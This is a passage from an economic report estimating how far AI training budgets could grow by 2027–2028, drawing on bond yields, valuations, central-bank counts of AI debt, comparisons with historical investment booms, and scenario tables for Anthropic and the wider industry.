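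Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries where people expected faster growth had higher long-term real interest rates, as the formula predicts. Long-term real rates in the United States were only about 1.5% when they published. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or catastrophic, within the next few decades.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or great abundance had become less likely.

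That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new model convinces investors a boom is approaching. But the sample covers only two years and a few releases, and inflation data or central bank decisions can move yields in the same weeks. Yields can also fall after the release of a good model because investors had expected a better one.

Using interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI faces broader objections. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would lower rates even if the economy grew faster. Pension funds and central banks buy many bonds because of rules or policy, whatever they think of AI. An investor who is sure that transformative AI is coming has to find a bet that pays before money matters less, and may have to hold it for years. Higher rates are ambiguous too, since heavy borrowing by governments and technology companies raises yields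 whether or not AI succeeds.

Bond yields are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but weak evidence of how much they will pay for AI shares. If shareholders accept a 5% return, profits of about $75 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output, can justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors can believe that Anthropic will earn that much without expecting the world's growth rate to change.

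### How much progress is already in the price

A signal can only raise a valuation if the price doesn't already reflect it. If the payoff stays the same, a company's value can grow at most by a factor of:

1 ÷ the chance of success that investors already assume

If investors think success has a 2% chance, the value could in principle rise fiftyfold, and an increase to 10% would raise it fivefold. If they already think the chance is 50%, the value could at most double. Any further gain would require investors to decide that success is worth more or will come sooner.

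Much of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that share prices already assume considerable success. Anthropic's valuation was 22 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's mathematical results didn't save its funding round, while reports of weaker revenue quickly sent AI shares down. Investors with such high hopes are easier to disappoint than to impress. One investor told the *Financial Times* that the "air has come out of the bubble", according to Landymore.

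Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, so the February price can't have fully reflected the growth that followed. Bond yields and GATE also suggest that investors haven't fully priced in AI growth, though for a much more extreme outcome. Wachter and Wachter note Dario Amodei's forecast that the industry's infrastructure spending will reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", well above current spending. They use investment data to infer how much growth companies expect from AI, reasoning that companies wouldn't build so much unless they expected it to pay. This may be a better measure than bond yields because it reflects the expectations of people who are spending money on AI, but it can't show whether those expectations are correct.

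The two sets of evidence are compatible if investors expect the leading developers to become very profitable but don't expect AI to do most human work soon. A somewhat better model would then add little to valuations, because investors already expect steady improvement. Strong evidence that AI could replace a large share of office work within a few years could still add a lot, because investors would raise their estimates of both the payoff and the chance of success.

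The size of the increase is very uncertain. The best recent guide is Anthropic's 2.5-fold revaluation, which took a 3.4-fold rise in revenue. Another 2.5-fold increase, from $1.5 trillion, would value Anthropic at about $3.8 trillion. If owners then sold 8% of the company, as they did in November, they could raise about $300 billion. A demonstration of capability without sales to customers might bring in much less, or raise one developer's value at its rivals' expense.

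## How large a jump could be financed in six, twelve and twenty-four months

Another big rise in its valuation might let Anthropic raise $300 billion, but many of the buyers would be investors who also finance its rivals, landlords and chip suppliers. The most that one developer can raise is therefore a poor guide to what the whole industry can raise. Central banks began measuring the industry's total borrowing closely in 2026, and their figures help to estimate how much more it can borrow.

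### What the central banks count

The November 2026 edition of the US Federal Reserve's twice-yearly financial stability report was the first in at least two years with a section on data-centre borrowing, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times as much as in all of 2023.

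Other totals for 2026 are lower. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a market estimate of $599 billion, while 金融界 counts nearly $368 billion of bonds from large cloud companies and data-centre developers. The estimates cover different borrowers and kinds of debt, so the smaller ones are not simply parts of the larger.

| Measure | Sum | What it counts |
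|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, new debt | Over $680 billion by October 2026 | Public sales and private securities that large institutions can trade, but not other private placements |
| Market estimate, new debt | $599 billion in 2026 | AI-related debt under a different definition |
| Bond data, new bonds | $368 billion by late October 2026 | Bonds of large cloud companies and data-centre developers |
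| Federal Reserve, debt outstanding | Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt tied to advanced computing that borrowers have yet to repay |
| Federal Reserve, other obligations | Over $3 trillion | Seven companies' unstarted leases (over $1 trillion), and their purchase contracts and guarantees (over $2 trillion) |
| Bank of England, total exposure | Just over $4 trillion | Large cloud companies' debt and their commitments outside the balance sheet |

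The two largest totals are roughly consistent. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects the seven companies' own debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. With the $3 trillion of other obligations, the total is about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's figure, although the two central banks cover somewhat different companies.

Neither total is a forecast of losses. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the $3 trillion from company filings and found that most of it is the seven companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or $120 billion. The total also counts payments due many years from now at their full value. The leases and orders will cover much of the equipment needed for a jump in training, so subtracting them all from the money available for that jump would be wrong.

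The central banks worry most about who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, credit funds and utilities, according to Lichtenberg. High-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier debt. Barr warned that investors may sell more heavily in a slump because they can't tell where the risk lies. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

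In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies invested more than they earned from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). That December, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years. The Dallas Fed gives a range of $3 trillion to $5 trillion over three to five years.

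### How much more the bond market could absorb

Governments, banks and companies sold $6.61 trillion of bonds worldwide by late October 2026, 15% more than a year earlier, according to 金融界. Large cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the increase, and their extra borrowing was twice that of governments. Amazon became the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. Even so, AI borrowers sold less than 6% of the bonds.

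AI-related debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from American non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. This is the market that suits AI borrowers best. If they sold twice as much debt and everyone else sold the same amount as before, their share would rise to 47%. Many funds would reach their limits on AI debt well before the share got that high.

By the Federal Reserve's count, AI borrowers are issuing about $820 billion of debt a year. Doubling that would add nearly as much debt as the entire growth in global bond sales in 2026. Investors worldwide probably have the money, but borrowers would have to raise it in many countries and pay higher interest rates.

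### AI and earlier investment booms

Investment in earlier booms provides another rough ceiling. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares average yearly investment in several of them with the size of the American economy. The peak figure for railways comes from a newsletter, *Financed Like Utilities*, and is much less reliable than the averages.

| Boom | Average share of US output | Peak share | Years to peak |
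|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Near 6% in the 1880s | 15 or more |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | — | — |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | — | — |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1–1.5% | About 4 |
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | — | About 0.4% | 2 |
| Apollo programme, from 1961 | — | About 0.4% | 5 |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8–3.6% | About 2.5% in 2026 and rising | — |

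Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 projection for AI assumes that the United States adds 200 gigawatts of data centres, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a later version of the same work, puts the total at $10.3 trillion.

Capital expenditure by the four large cloud companies and Oracle equalled about 0.8% of American output in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, and analysts expected about 2.5% in 2026. Not all of that is AI investment in the United States, but the expected increase in 2026 alone is more than twice the share of output that either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak.

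If AI investment reached the railways' 6%, it would total about $1.9 trillion a year, 2.4 times what analysts expected from the five companies in 2026. The country has probably invested at such a rate before, though it took much longer to get there and relied heavily on European savings. Railway tracks also lasted for decades, whereas AI chips may need replacing after about five years, so companies would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain the capacity built in an AI boom of that size.

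### How heavy borrowing raises interest rates

Because savings are limited, when AI companies want to borrow much more, interest rates rise until savers provide more money or other borrowers give up their plans. Long-term rates rise most, because the companies sell many bonds that take decades to mature. Brill notes that such bonds were fairly scarce at the start of 2026, until heavy borrowing by technology companies, along with company takeovers, ended the shortage.

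Some US government bond yields reached their highest level since 2002 that autumn, according to 金融界. AI was only one of several causes, along with expensive oil and the selling of French government debt. But Johanna Chua, an economist at Citigroup, said central banks were starting to recognise that AI investment raises demand for capital and puts upward pressure on the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

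Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use an economic model to estimate that the transition to AI raises the interest rate on safe debt by about half a percentage point. They estimate that it also raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 percentage points, because the outcome is so uncertain.

The higher cost of borrowing would hurt AI projects with long loans more than those with short ones. Raising the interest rate from 7% to 8% increases yearly payments by less than 3% on a five-year loan for chips and by 8% on a 20-year loan for a building.

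Share sales are more sensitive. A simple formula for a company's value is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (return that investors require − growth rate of profit)

With a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, a company is worth 25 times its profit. If the required return rises by half a point, the multiple falls to about 22. If it rises by 3.5 points, the multiple falls to 13, and the company can raise only about half as much money for the same dilution. Faster expected growth could offset the fall, and should for companies that investors expect to win. Others might find it much harder to sell shares even while the industry grew.

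### How funding can stop suddenly

Rising rates slow investment gradually, but investors can also withdraw almost all at once. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable much faster than their sales could pay for. They covered the gap by selling shares and bonds and borrowing from their equipment suppliers. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

Telecom companies couldn't sell shares at the old prices, and lenders stopped trusting forecasts of demand. A company that had spent $100 for every $60 it earned had to cut its spending by 40% immediately, even if it hadn't lost any customers. Some companies couldn't finish their networks or pay their debts. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with more than $100 billion of assets. Bankrupt companies' cables then sold cheaply, so the new owners could undercut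 the companies that had survived. Telecom investment in the United States fell by roughly half in three years.

An event unrelated to the industry can also cut off funding. The Franco-Prussian War broke out in 1870 while the American banker Jay Cooke was raising money for a railway. Two years of turmoil in European markets reduced demand for American securities, and the Rothschilds would underwrite US railway bonds only with a government guarantee, according to Fortune (2026). Cooke's bank failed in September 1873 and set off a financial panic.

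According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Federal Reserve also compares the AI build-out with the telecom boom and thinks investment may soon outpace that of the 1990s. But the large cloud companies have much stronger cash flow, which limited their need to borrow until 2026. Over the four quarters to September, they earned slightly more cash than they invested. They could keep building at that rate without new investors, though their shareholders might not allow it.

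A sudden stop would hurt developers and the smaller companies that rent out chips much more. OpenAI's revenue covered only about a third of its costs in 2025, so it would have to make deep cuts once its cash ran out. Anthropic could keep operating for years with about $250 billion in hand. Global computing capacity would continue to grow for some months in either case, because companies have already paid for equipment on its way. Most of the damage to training would come a year or more after the money stopped.

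### Building the estimate

These limits make it possible to estimate how far training budgets could rise by June 2027, December 2027 and December 2028. The estimate uses one formula:

multiple = 1 + (new money × share working × share for training) ÷ current training budget

The result compares the yearly rate of spending on that date with today's. A multiple of 3 means that the training budget has tripled.

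New money also has to be expressed as a yearly figure. For a developer that rents computing, that figure is the extra rent it could afford each year. For a company that buys equipment, it is the purchase price spread over five years.

The "share working" is the part of the new money that pays for computing already running by the given date. If it is below 100%, equipment is the limit because the developer has money it can't yet use, and if it is 100%, money is the limit. The cautious, middle and high cases below are judgements based on the evidence so far, without exact probabilities.

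### One developer: Anthropic

Anthropic is the best example because its accounts are public. It spent between $3.1 billion and $4.8 billion on training and research computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $16 billion a year at the midpoint.

The cautious case assumes that Anthropic raises nothing more and spends its $250 billion over four years, or about $60 billion a year. In the other cases it spends its cash over two and a half years. The middle case adds a $120 billion share sale within twelve months and another in the following year, both at November's valuation. The high case adds a $120 billion sale within six months. Alternatively, if a striking advance raises Anthropic's value to $3.8 trillion, it sells $300 billion of shares within the first year and another $300 billion in the second.

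Anthropic's contracts are the best guide to how much computing will be ready. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. If its payments rise by an equal amount each quarter, their annual rate will be $37 billion higher by spring 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026, and $62 billion higher by the end of 2027. The middle case follows this path for the first year. In the cautious case, just over half of that computing arrives on time. The high case requires Anthropic to rent much more, as it did from SpaceX in 2026.

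| Date | Case | New money a year | Share working | Share for training | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Cautious | $60 billion | 35% | 25% | 1.3 |
| | Middle | $100 billion | 35% | 50% | 2.1 |
| | High | $150 billion | 40% | 75% | 3.8 |
| Twelve months | Cautious | $60 billion | 60% | 25% | 1.6 |
| | Middle | $150 billion | 40% | 50% | 2.9 |
| | High | $220 billion | 50% | 75% | 6.2 |
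| Twenty-four months | Cautious | $60 billion | 100% | 25% | 1.9 |
| | Middle | $200 billion | 60% | 50% | 4.8 |
| | High | $340 billion | 60% | 75% | 10.6 |

Anthropic could roughly double its training budget in six months and triple it in a year without unusual luck. A tenfold increase appears only in the high case, after two years. It would require about $200 billion a year of extra computing, and the equipment to provide that computing would cost $800 billion to $1 trillion.

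Even in the middle case, Anthropic's total computing bill grows more slowly than it has recently. The bill has been quadrupling every year, but in the middle case it takes two years to quadruple, from $40 billion to $160 billion. The $160 billion is still more than Anthropic has contracted for, since its commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030.

OpenAI would get a smaller multiple from the same money because its planned training budget is already $36 billion. If it had $60 billion a year of extra computing running by December 2027 and used half for training, its training budget would rise 1.8-fold, compared with 2.9-fold for Anthropic. OpenAI is also more likely to run short of money first, judging by its difficult autumn funding round.

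### The whole industry

Nobody publishes the industry's total training budget, so this is a rough estimate. The large cloud companies and Oracle will have invested $1.43 trillion from 2024 to 2026, or about $290 billion a year over a five-year equipment life. If a third of that annual cost goes to training and research, the budget is about $100 billion a year, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half. This estimate counts all of the companies' investment as AI equipment but omits equipment owned by others, so the two errors partly cancel.

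To avoid double counting, the estimate includes only money owners use to buy equipment, and leaves out developers' share sales and suppliers' investments in developers.

| Money for equipment in a year | Cautious | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies' own cash | $0.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| New debt | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| Sovereign funds and other direct equity | — | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
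| Total | $0.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

In the cautious case, AI borrowing falls by about three-quarters and the cloud companies hold back some of their cash, as they might in a sudden stop. The middle case assumes that borrowing continues at 2026's pace but only half of the money pays for equipment within the year, because companies also refinance old debt, build reserves and pay for later work. Its total is close to the $1.08 trillion that analysts expected five companies alone to spend in 2027. In the high case, AI investment reaches the same share of American output as railway investment did at its peak.

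About 30% of the equipment is working after six months in all three cases. In the cautious and middle cases, that rises to 60% after a year and 80% after two. In the high case, it reaches only 50% and 70% because suppliers can't keep up. Training takes 20% of new computing in the cautious case, a third in the middle case and half in the high case.

The last column adds equipment that companies had bought by December 2026 but not yet switched on. At $1 trillion of spending a year and a delay of almost five months, that is about $400 billion.

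| Date | Case | Multiple from new money | Including equipment already bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Cautious | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| | Middle | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| | High | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Twelve months | Cautious | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| | Middle | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| | High | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Twenty-four months | Cautious | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| | Middle | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| | High | 3.7 | 4.1 |

New money hardly affects the industry's training within six months. Most of the growth in that period comes from equipment companies have already paid for.

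The industry's multiples are much lower than Anthropic's because one developer can take a larger share of the supply. In the middle case, Anthropic would use roughly a quarter of all the equipment that enters service over the two years, which several developers could not all do at once.

Computing power should grow faster than budgets, since newer chips do more work per dollar. The computing power of chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the five companies' capital expenditure was due to grow 1.9-fold in 2026. That suggests each dollar buys about a third more computing power every year. Shortages have the opposite effect because they raise prices. If new computing power cost 50% more, Anthropic's extra $60 billion a year in the middle case at twelve months would buy only what $40 billion buys now. Its training budget would rise 2.9-fold in dollars, but only 2.3-fold at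 today's prices.

### Moving existing chips to training

Developers can also move chips from serving customers to training within weeks, without raising money. Anthropic spends about $24 billion a year on computing for customers, according to a midpoint estimate. OpenAI plans to spend $14 billion in 2026.

| Customers' computing moved to training | Anthropic's multiple | OpenAI's multiple |
|---|---|---|
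| A quarter | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Half | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| All | 2.5 | 1.4 |

If Anthropic moved a quarter of the computing that serves its customers to training, it could lose about $17 billion a year in revenue, assuming sales fell in proportion. It could afford that for a while, but investors who value the company mainly for its sales might pay much less for its shares. OpenAI would gain less from such a move because training already takes most of its computing.

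In the middle case at six months, new computing would bring Anthropic's training budget to 2.1 times today's level, and Anthropic could raise that to about 2.5 times by also moving to training a quarter of the computing that now serves customers. The high case already gives three-quarters of new computing to training, so Anthropic would have less room to cut service further without losing customers.

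### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from Anthropic's middle case at twelve months, a multiple of 2.9, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Share for training | 25% to 75% | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Share working by the date | 20% to 60% | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Current training budget | $19 billion to $12 billion | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| New money, if suppliers can deliver only $60 billion a year | $60 billion to $220 billion | 2.9 throughout |

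More money makes no difference in the last row because Anthropic already has more than it can use. It would have to lose over half of the $150 billion a year assumed in the middle case before its training budget shrank. A faster supplier, or a decision to serve fewer new customers, would help much more than another share sale.

Equipment therefore limits a well-funded developer at six and twelve months. At twenty-four months, equipment is still the limit in the middle and high cases, but money is the limit in the cautious case because Anthropic has used all the computing it can pay for. A less well-funded developer can run out of money much earlier, even while computing is available to rent.

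For the industry, money matters more over twenty-four months than over shorter periods. Chips and data centres ordered in early 2027 can be working by the end of 2028, so more funding now would add to training then. In the middle case at twenty-four months, excluding equipment already bought, the multiple ranges from 1.7 to 3.0 if only the funding varies, and from 1.8 to 2.9 if only the share for training varies. Power connections and memory could still hold back much of the extra equipment, especially if every company ordered it at once.

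A determined government could finance a larger jump than in these cases. One percent of American output is about $315 billion a year, so two years of spending at that rate would buy $630 billion of equipment. If 80% of it was working by the end of 2028 and the government used it only for training, it would add about $100 billion a year to training budgets, as much as the whole industry's training budget today. But unless factories expanded, the government would be taking many of those chips from companies that had planned to buy them.
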